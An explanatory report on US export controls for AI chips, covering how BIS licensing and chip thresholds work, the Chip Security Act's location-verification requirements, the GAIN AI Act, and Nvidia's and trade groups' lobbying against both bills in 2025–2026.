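# How Nvidia and the chip industry lobbied against export bills in the US Congress, 2025–2026

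## How the United States controls AI chip exports, and where Congress comes in

Export controls limit which goods may leave a country, where they may go and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, chiefly to keep the most powerful chips out of China. Until 2025 the executive branch wrote almost all of these limits. Members of Congress then tried to put some of their own into law. The Chip Security Act would require location verification, or a similar method of checking that an exported AI chip is in the country its licence names. The GAIN AI Act would make sellers offer advanced chips to American buyers before offering them to buyers in China and other restricted countries. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and several trade groups opposed both bills.

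### Why AI chips are under control

An AI chip performs many simple calculations at once, and a developer with more chips can train a stronger model or serve more users. Only a few companies can make these chips, and the memory they need is also scarce, as ABC News explained in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). American firms design the leading chips, so the US government can withhold them from other countries.

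The chips are also "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military applications. In *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which writes briefings for members of Congress, said the controls aim to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the computing they provide, and to slow its efforts to make such chips itself. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", China seeks to put commercial advances to military use, so American officials are only partly reassured when a buyer there is a civilian company.

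People who share those aims disagree about whether selling chips to China serves them, and much of the argument over the bills is about this question. Some argue that sales keep Chinese developers reliant on American products, and that a ban pushes China to build its own. Others reply that China had already set out to build its own (its national semiconductor policy dates from 2014), and that American sales meet demand that Chinese factories cannot yet meet.

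### How BIS decides on a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls on AI chips. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president broad power over dual-use exports. BIS keeps a numbered list of controlled items, and AI chips are listed under 3A090. If a chip fits that entry and the entry covers its destination, the seller needs an export licence, which is permission from the Commerce Department to send the product to a given buyer or country.

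The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any export license application. President Clinton created the current procedure by executive order in 1995. CRS describes its stages in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Commerce grants the application, moves to deny it, asks for more information or refers it to other departments | 9 days |
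| Review | State, Defense and Energy recommend approval or denial; silence counts as no objection | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair decides after reading the recommendations | 14 days |
| First appeal | Assistant secretaries of the four departments vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Second appeal | The four department secretaries vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Final appeal | The president decides | 5 days to appeal, no limit to decide |

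A license application must be resolved or sent to the president within 90 days of registration, though time spent on some steps, such as a request for more information, may not count. Commerce has the advantage early on because its secretary picks the chair of the Operating Committee. A department that objects to the chair's decision must appeal and win a majority. The president can settle the matter either way.

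The chance of getting an export license depends heavily on the review policy that BIS applies to the product and destination. Under a "presumption of denial", reviewers start out expecting to refuse the application. CRS reports in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) that some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export. Under "case-by-case" review, reviewers judge each application on its facts, which makes a sale possible. BIS chooses between the two policies by regulation.

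### How to calculate total processing power

Entry 3A090 sorts chips mainly by a score for computing speed, total processing power (the regulation's own term is "total processing performance", or TPP). BIS gave the formula in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of "multiply-accumulate" steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the larger of the two numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If it can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the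 highest score.

A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers gets the same score, 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. Chips usually run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length cancels most of that effect.

A data-centre chip falls in the strictest category if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. Without this second test, a company could sell many small chips in place of one large one. A chip that scores 2,000 with 300 square millimetres of these circuits has a density of about 6.7, which puts it in the strictest category. If the same score came from 400 square millimetres,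 the density would be 5 and the chip would fall in a lower category.

The score leaves out memory, which matters a lot when a finished AI model answers users' questions. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, had reduced computing power but fast memory. In January 2026, BIS wrote a new threshold for sales to China that limited both memory speed and total processing power.

### The controls from 2022 to 2025

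BIS first required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022, and the limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, with a slower link between chips (400 gigabytes a second, down from 600) that kept them below the limit. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the thresholds to use total processing power and performance density. The new thresholds covered the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below them. BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory in 2024. On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries needed no licences. Most other countries could buy through approved data centres, under a ceiling on computing power for each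 company in each country. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered the "weights" (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. Companies like Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it, Nextgov reported in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule and told enforcement staff not to apply it. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier.

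Nvidia later compared the GAIN AI Act to the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was a regulation, which the next administration dropped within four months, while the act would have been a statute.

### Why a rule and a statute differ

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and take public comments before they change a regulation. The 2018 act exempts export controls from that requirement, so BIS can impose or lift a limit immediately.

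In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for exports of H200-class chips to buyers in China with case-by-case review. It made the change through *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect the day it was published. In March the department dropped a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

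In November BIS added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and for chips going to data centres that give companies with headquarters in China remote use of a large amount of computing. The threshold for remote use is 12 million points of total processing power, or the equivalent of 2,500 chips that score 4,800 each, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not BIS itself.

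The November rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had stayed in the regulations for eighteen months while officials declined to enforce it. At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, had reviewed the order not to enforce the rule. It concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the order was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. A second law firm, Pillsbury, warned exporters that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that they should weigh the risk of ignoring it.

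Congress can make an export limit much harder for a president to remove by writing it into law. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the 2018 act delegates much of that power over exports to the president with no expiry date. Congress can take some of it back by passing another law, and a president who disliked the new limit would need both chambers to vote for a repeal.

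This is why a company may fight a bill that would forbid little more than current policy does. A company under a strict rule can hope for a milder one next year, and it has only a few officials to persuade. The January 2026 rule, for example, requires an exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and it limits shipments to China to half of what the company ships to American customers. These conditions are close to what supporters of the GAIN AI Act wanted, but BIS can drop them at any time, so supporters of the bills prefer a statute.

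The 2018 act forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application, but the Trump administration tied a 25% import tariff to H200 sales. The Congressional Research Service called it debatable whether the tariff breaks this prohibition, and was unsure who would have standing to sue to enforce it.

### How a bill gets into the defence act

Few bills become law on their own. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets US defence policy, has passed every year for more than six decades, so members of Congress try to attach other bills to it. To block one of those bills, a president would have to veto the whole act.

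The House and Senate each write their own version of the annual defense authorization bill. For the fiscal 2027 bill, seven House Armed Services subcommittees drafted their parts, the chairman proposed a combined text, and the full committee amended it, according to the committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*. The House Rules Committee then decides which further amendments may reach the floor. The Senate Armed Services Committee drafts its version separately, and Senate floor time is scarce. In the autumn of 2025, the Senate bill stalled, and senators were considering only 17 amendments as part of a deal to advance it, according to the law firm Mintz in *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*.

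Negotiators from the two chambers then settle the differences, sometimes in a formal conference committee and often in private talks among the leaders of the Armed Services committees. Negotiators can drop a provision that appears in only one version or, more rarely, one that appears in both. Each chamber then votes on the compromise text.

Export controls face a further hurdle here because they fall under the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, not the Armed Services committees. GAO's *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025), a report on another BIS rule, went to the leaders of those two committees. By custom, the negotiators ask the chairs of the committees with jurisdiction, and usually the senior members from the other party, to agree to a provision before it goes into the final text. One refusal can keep it out without a recorded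 vote. Party leaders and the White House also press their views at this stage, so lobbyists who have lost on the floor have another good opportunity to influence the bill.

### The main actors

Jensen Huang and two partners founded Nvidia in 1993 to make graphics chips for computer games. It now designs AI chips, including the H20, the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips. Its main American rival in AI chips, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), is subject to the same export controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, is the main US trade group for chip companies.

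In the Senate, Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, and Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act. Cotton was also the first Republican to publicly endorse Banks's bill, according to Mintz. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, is her party's senior member on the Banking Committee. In the House, Brian Mast, a Republican from Florida, chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, and Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois and a physicist by training, is among the sponsors of the Chip Security Act.

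David Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when the GAIN AI Act came before the Senate in 2025. As Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick oversees BIS.

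## Tracking exported chips: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

An export licence names a buyer and a destination, but once a chip leaves the United States, BIS has few ways to find out whether it reached that destination. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025 to make exported AI chips traceable. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced a nearly identical bill in the House that month with seven co-sponsors, including Bill Foster.

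### The evidence of smuggling

Smugglers usually move chips through a third country, as Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company in a place like Malaysia imports the chips legally. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000.

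Reporters and investigators have found evidence of this trade. The New York Times found vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly selling the H100, which has needed a licence for China since 2022. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly on evidence that chips were going from Singapore to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The Financial Times found that, over three months, $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China after brief stops in Southeast Asian ports. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that DeepSeek had used advanced Nvidia chips. The committee described the Chip Security Act as a response to the concerns in its DeepSeek report, according to ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026).

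Estimates of the total are less certain, because smugglers hide what they do. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, puts the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, in *The Chip Security Act*. Its figure is in the same range as the Financial Times's finding, which would come to $4 billion over a full year.

In March 2026, federal prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The case gave the Chip Security Act new urgency in the House, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

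When the bill was new, in May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a trip to Taiwan, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He said that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes, so nobody could slip it into a backpack, and that buyers monitor themselves carefully. But on the route Grunewald describes, the goods travel as freight under new labels, so their weight is no obstacle. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he did believe smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips.

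### What the original bill required

Cotton's U.S. Senate bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), covers the chips that BIS lists under 3A090, the main entry for AI chips. It also covers a related chip entry, the matching entries for computers, and any later entry that replaces or closely resembles these. The bill's duties apply to exports to every foreign country, including allies, and to transfers between holders within a foreign country.

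Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to require location verification on every covered product before export. The "chip security mechanism" used could be software, firmware (the basic software stored on a device), hardware or something physical. Commerce could demand only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, which rules out anything still in development. The bill does not specify what would happen if no technique met that standard.

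Licence holders would have a duty to report to the head of BIS. They would have to do so promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip

- was somewhere other than the location in the licence application,
- had gone to a different user, or
- had undergone tampering or attempted tampering, including attempts to fool the location check.

The bill would also let Commerce itself verify who owns exported chips and where they are. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and user, and could require licence holders to supply the information.

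In a second stage, Commerce and the Defense Department would study within a year what other mechanisms to add, how much they would cost, and whether they would slow the chips down or create new security holes. The study would cover "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computing a chip is doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Commerce would then have two years to require any mechanism it judged appropriate.

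A way to disable a smuggled chip remotely would modify its functionality, and so would "geofencing", which makes a chip stop working or work less well outside an approved area. The May 2025 text neither requires nor rules out these measures.

In return, the sponsors offered the prospect of easier exports. Commerce would report to Congress each year for three years, including any recommendations for loosening the controls on chips with approved mechanisms. Senator Tom Cotton argued that the added security would let the United States keep expanding access to its technology, according to his office.

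### How the text changed

House drafters rewrote much of the bill within ten weeks. Their 15 July 2025 draft, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), was closer to the industry's position on nearly every point that companies had disputed.

| Provision | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for location verification | 180 days | One year |
| Acceptable methods | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism | Adds examples: on-site audits or inventories, certification by American-run operators, and signal timing |
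| Products covered | Everything under the listed entries | Only products marketed for AI data centres |
| Later study | Includes workload verification and changes to smuggled chips' functionality | Drops both |
| Kill switches and geofencing | No clause | Nothing in the act directs Commerce to require them |
| Hardware trackers | No clause | Nothing in the act directs Commerce to require them |
| Companies that only manufacture chips for others | No clause | Exempt |

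The inventory option changed the bill substantially by allowing checks that needed no signal from the chip. An auditor could visit a data centre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the export records. An American cloud company that ran its own data centre abroad could certify that all its chips were still there, if Commerce was satisfied that the company controlled them securely.

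The July draft also dealt with foreign competition. Commerce would assess rival chips every year and could issue a "foreign direct product rule", which extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. If such a rule failed to solve the problem, Commerce could waive the act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice.

The act's clause on kill switches is a "rule of construction", a guide to how courts and officials should read the rest of the act. Under it, nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that might "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, with kill switches and geofencing given as examples. Commerce could not cite the act as an order to impose a kill switch, but the clause does not limit its powers under other laws. Some supporters therefore overstate the clause, including the CAIS Action Fund,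 which claims that the act "explicitly forbids" such features.

Huizenga kept most of this language in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an August draft amendment to attach the bill to the defence act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version on 26 March 2026. The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. According to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident that they will not reach the Chinese military.

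The committee's version requires less than the original. A mechanism must reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", but only "to the maximum extent practicable". An exporter could satisfy that without knowing exactly where a chip is. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, criticised this version as too soft in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill requires only "periodic" audits, and Rehman argued that inspections should be random or at very short notice, like nuclear inspections. Rehman also thought the deadlines were too long and suspected that industry pressure had lengthened them, but noted that Commerce could act sooner.

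In December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defence act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

### How to tell where a chip is from a delay

Satellite positioning is of little use here. GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and people can fake them easily. Supporters of the bill usually have another method in mind, delay-based verification, which works out how far away a chip could be from the time it takes to answer a message:

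1. An operator sets up a trusted "landmark" server at a known location, close to where the chip should be.
2. The landmark sends the chip a message and records the time.
3. The chip sends back a reply that it has signed with a secret key. Modern AI chips already carry such keys, so the signature proves which chip is answering.
4. The landmark checks the signature and records when the reply arrived.
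5. The landmark turns the total time into a maximum distance.

The calculation in the last step is short:

**Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Suppose a reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the landmark sent its message. The signal travelled out and back, so it took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip is at most 300 × 2.5 = 750 km from the landmark. Light is slower in optical fibre, at about 200 km per millisecond, so the limit over a fibre connection is about 500 km. The chip is probably closer still, because cables rarely run in a straight line and the chip takes some time to produce its reply.

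Suppose the licence is for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. Southern China is well over 1,500 km away, so a 5-millisecond reply to a landmark in the city shows that the chip is not in China. A 30-millisecond reply would be inconclusive, because the chip could be as far as 4,500 km away or nearby on a slow network.

Many things can slow a chip's reply, but the signal cannot travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow one is only a reason to investigate. Any check of this kind can still be evaded.

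Precision depends on how close the landmark is to the chip. The CAIS Action Fund describes a method accurate to about 50 miles (80 km). Over fibre, that requires the chip to reply within 0.8 milliseconds, which is possible only if the landmark is nearby. Precision matters most near China's borders. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 km from China, so a 5-millisecond reply to a landmark there would not show whether the chip was in China.

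According to Transformer, IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. IAPS research also suggests that updating the chips' firmware might cost less than $1 million. Engineers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so the system might need less new equipment than IAPS assumed. By comparison, one smuggled shipment of 10,000 chips would be worth more than $350 million at the prices that the CAIS Action Fund's estimate implies.

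These are supporters' estimates for a system that nobody had yet run at full scale, and they leave out customers' costs for installing and maintaining the software. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be small compared with the value of the chips.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia objected to building controls into chips that could disable them remotely without the user's knowledge or consent. It attributed the idea to "some pundits and policymakers". The post does not mention the Chip Security Act or location checks.

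Nvidia's main argument is that a kill switch would make its chips less secure. Its graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip it sells for AI, also run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. An attacker who gained control of the switch could shut down everything that depended on it. Engineers normally try to avoid such single points of failure by building several layers of protection, so that no one flaw can bring down a whole system.

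The company also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip allowed the government to read encrypted messages using keys held in reserve. Researchers found serious flaws in it, the prospect of government access deterred users, and the government eventually abandoned the project. Nvidia argued that a kill switch would repeat the mistake and "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

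This is a strong case against kill switches, but very little of it applies to a location check. A server that measures how long a chip takes to reply cannot turn the chip off. The CAIS Action Fund pointed out that a chip would keep working normally after being moved, since the check only reports its location. The comparison with the Clipper Chip has the same weakness, because the Clipper Chip gave the government access to people's communications, while a delay measurement reveals only a chip's approximate region and none of its data.

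Nvidia itself distinguished between software and hardware. It accepted "optional software features, controlled by the user", citing smartphone features such as "find my phone". A timing check can run as a software update, so it could meet part of that description. But a check required by law would not be optional, and this is the part of Nvidia's objection that does apply to the bill.

Other critics objected to the location checks themselves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argued in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location verification could make chips less secure, because any new software that answers outside messages gives attackers another thing to probe. Supporters replied that the check would use "remote attestation", a feature that lets a chip prove its identity and condition to a distant computer. Nvidia already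 sells this feature to customers who process confidential data, so much of the exposure already exists.

That reply is reasonable, but the bill's schedule gives the critics some support. In the May 2025 text, location verification becomes mandatory after 180 days, while the study of new vulnerabilities is due after a year. Huizenga's August draft extended these deadlines to one year and two years. In both versions, exporters would have to install the first mechanism before Commerce had finished examining the risks. The later drafts partly make up for this, since they do not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that undermines a chip's cybersecurity.

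The government could also learn more than supporters suggest. According to the CAIS Action Fund, location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem to report. Yet every 2025 version of the bill would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every advanced American AI chip abroad, and demand that information from licence holders. Commerce might never track the chips live, but a foreign customer could reasonably object to such a record, even if the chip had no kill switch.

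The fear of stronger controls has some basis. The original bill told Commerce to study ways of changing how smuggled chips function, although the House drafters had removed that phrase before Nvidia published its post. Foster has since said that he plans stricter legislation, which would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and verification of that licence before the chip could connect. That would be much closer to what Nvidia warned about.

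### China's summons and the question of trust

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers. The tracking legislation appears to have added to Chinese concerns, according to Transformer. Nvidia denied that its chips contained kill switches or backdoors, and argued the same at greater length in its August post.

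The summons strengthened the trust argument by giving Nvidia an actual example of how a foreign government might react. The government of one of its largest markets had begun questioning the safety of a chip while the bill was still in committee. If other governments did the same, customers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and the United States would have less influence over where AI chips go.

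The episode is weaker evidence about the bill itself. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below the thresholds in entry 3A090, so the Chip Security Act probably would not have covered it. China's government also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it would have reason to raise doubts about American ones whatever Congress did. The bill would mainly track chips sold to buyers in places like Malaysia and the Gulf, and China's reaction is a poor guide to theirs. Huawei's chips remained far behind Nvidia's in quality and quantity in 2025, which limited how many buyers could switch away from Nvidia.

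Supporters argue that tracking would instead help those buyers. The CAIS Action Fund says a government that cannot track chips must either block sales to countries where smuggling is common or accept that some chips will go missing. With tracking, it could allow more sales to more countries. The bill would require Commerce to tell Congress each year about any controls it thought could be loosened, and the July 2025 draft suggested faster licensing for chips with enhanced mechanisms. But neither version requires Commerce to approve more sales, so buyers who accepted tracking would still depend on future officials to allow them.

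### The trade groups' letter

The SIA, the technology trade group TechNet and other industry bodies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and warned that the bill could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". They wanted Congress to wait for a full review of technical feasibility and standards. They also said that nobody had tested the technology in use around the world, and that many data centres are "air-gapped", or not connected to outside networks.

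Air-gapped chips were a serious problem for the original bill, because a chip with no outside connection cannot respond to a landmark server. Its definition allowed physical mechanisms, but exporters had no assurance that a simple inventory would count. The July 2025 draft named audits and inventories as acceptable methods, which largely resolves the objection.

The complaint about the 180-day deadline was also fair. Companies usually need two to three years to make major changes to a chip's design, so 180 days would be too short if the bill required new hardware. A software update could be faster. James Petrie, a computing security expert at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, found from Nvidia's own documents that its processors already contained the necessary key. IAPS thought six months might be enough. The drafters still doubled the time to a year, and added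 that nothing in the act directed Commerce to require hardware trackers.

The CAIS Action Fund, which supported the bill, called the demand for testing at global scale a "Catch-22", because companies were opposing deployment and then citing the lack of deployment as proof that the technology would not work. The fund also noted that companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up, and quoted White House adviser David Sacks as saying that they "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". The companies' profit motive does not make their objection wrong, but Congress could have addressed it by requiring a pilot in a few countries before extending the rule to the rest.

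The SIA still opposed the bill after the drafts had changed. On 3 March, its president, John Neuffer, said in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that the group could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The May 2025 text was still formally before both chambers then, but the version that the House committee approved three weeks later allowed inspections with no on-chip mechanism. Some supporters also described the bill as if it covered only technology. The day before the committee met, FDD Action's *Support H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act, and Other Measures* (2026) told members that the bill would make chip manufacturers adopt "technical security measures".

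Some opponents proposed giving BIS more money and staff instead. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* makes this case, and BIS does lack the staff for the job. But investigators still need to know where to look, and when a shell company has vanished, there may be nobody left to question. A location check would give a larger staff better leads, so the two proposals complement each other.

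The industry was divided over the bill. A group of companies wrote in support of it in 2026, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. One of them, GeoComply, sells location-checking services and so stood to gain if the bill became law.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia was developing location tracking while trade groups were questioning whether it was feasible. The company had already said that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop", according to the CAIS Action Fund. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had been demonstrating such a feature privately for months. The feature could indicate which country a chip was in, and customers could choose to install it as a software update.

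Nvidia announced the service the next day. According to TechRound, it would come first to Blackwell chips, which have better attestation features than earlier generations, and would time messages between customers' machines and Nvidia's servers. Supporters of the bill had been proposing this delay-based method. Nvidia stressed that customers would choose whether to install the software. "There is no kill switch," it told CNBC, in a report that Vietnam Star republished. It also assured customers that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

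Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the tool was called Fleet Intelligence and was free to any customer with Nvidia's three latest generations of data-centre chips. In November, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

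On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia said the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it judges location from data sent by the servers and from communication delays. Nvidia also said it would continue its checks at customers' sites after delivery. These checks resemble the audits that the House drafts allow.

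Foster says that Nvidia had privately accepted much earlier that chip tracking was feasible. When its representatives discussed the bill's technical details with him, he recalled, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." MIT Technology Review published his account in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026) summarised it. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and his account rests on his word alone, because Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions. However, the account is consistent with what Nvidia later built.

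It is now hard to argue that tracking was unworkable, because the software runs on chips that Nvidia has already sold, and customers on several continents can install it without changing any hardware. In July 2025 the trade groups could fairly say that nobody had tested the technology at scale, but that argument is much weaker now that more than 100,000 chips are enrolled.

The new requirement also weakens part of the trust argument. In August 2025 Nvidia defended monitoring software by saying that customers used it with their "knowledge and consent". Fifteen months later it made the software compulsory for a group of foreign customers, which it probably would not have done if it expected them to switch to Huawei. However, a condition of sale set by Nvidia may alarm customers less than an order from the US government, and Nvidia can drop it at any time.

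It is not yet clear from Fleet Intelligence whether tracking would stop much smuggling, and Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent it. An honest cloud company that installs the tool can show where its chips are. But the typical smuggler, according to Grunewald, is a distributor or a shell company, and Nvidia's requirement covers these only if they are also neoclouds. The Chip Security Act would apply to every covered chip that leaves the country, whoever buys it. If the CAIS Action Fund's estimate is right, Nvidia's programme still includes fewer chips than smugglers took to China in 2024 alone.

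## American buyers first: the GAIN AI Act and the case against it

Senator Jim Banks wrote the GAIN AI Act to deal with chips that reach China with the US government's permission, whereas the Chip Security Act deals with those that get there illegally. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes the bill as a response to the Trump administration's reversal in 2025, when it planned to block exports of Nvidia's H20 and then decided to allow them. Under the bill, Nvidia could still have sold to Chinese companies, but American customers would have had the first chance to buy. Banks called his proposal "simply an American first amendment" to the defence act, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

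The sponsors rewrote the bill several times between August and November 2025. Many critics published their objections before the last rewrite, so some of the best-known complaints are about clauses that are not in the final text.

### How the scope narrowed

Banks introduced the bill in August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025), and a version appeared in the Senate's draft defence act on 2 September. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) reported that this version put American buyers ahead of all foreign ones, including those in allied countries. It also reported that the government would refuse export licences for any chip with a total processing power of 4,800 or more, wherever the buyer was. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, so the ban would have ended exports of every leading AI chip.

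The 4,800 figure seems to have had much less force than that. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* quoted a passage from the bill that begins "It should be the policy of the United States", wording Congress uses for statements of opinion. Banks and Elizabeth Warren filed their own amendment on 2 September, and in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) the figure is in a "sense of Congress" clause, which is not binding. BIS could have cited the clause when refusing a licence, but nothing required it to refuse one because of a chip's score.

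John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed a matching amendment in the House. It also used 4,800 as one of several thresholds for which chips the bill covered. Both amendments required BIS to refuse a licence if the seller had not filed a certification about American customers.

The two amendments were already narrower than the version in the early reports. Sellers would have needed a licence for every country except those on three official lists of partners, which include most American allies. The certification applied only to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and to "countries of concern", which host, or intend to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. A sale to Malaysia, for example, would have needed a licence but probably no certification.

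Moolenaar's amendment never reached a floor vote in the House, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts on Mondaq. The Senate passed its defence act, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October. Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process*, describe provisions much like those of the Banks–Warren amendment. Baker Botts also lists a promise that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside their home markets. That promise does not appear in the other summary or the later bill.

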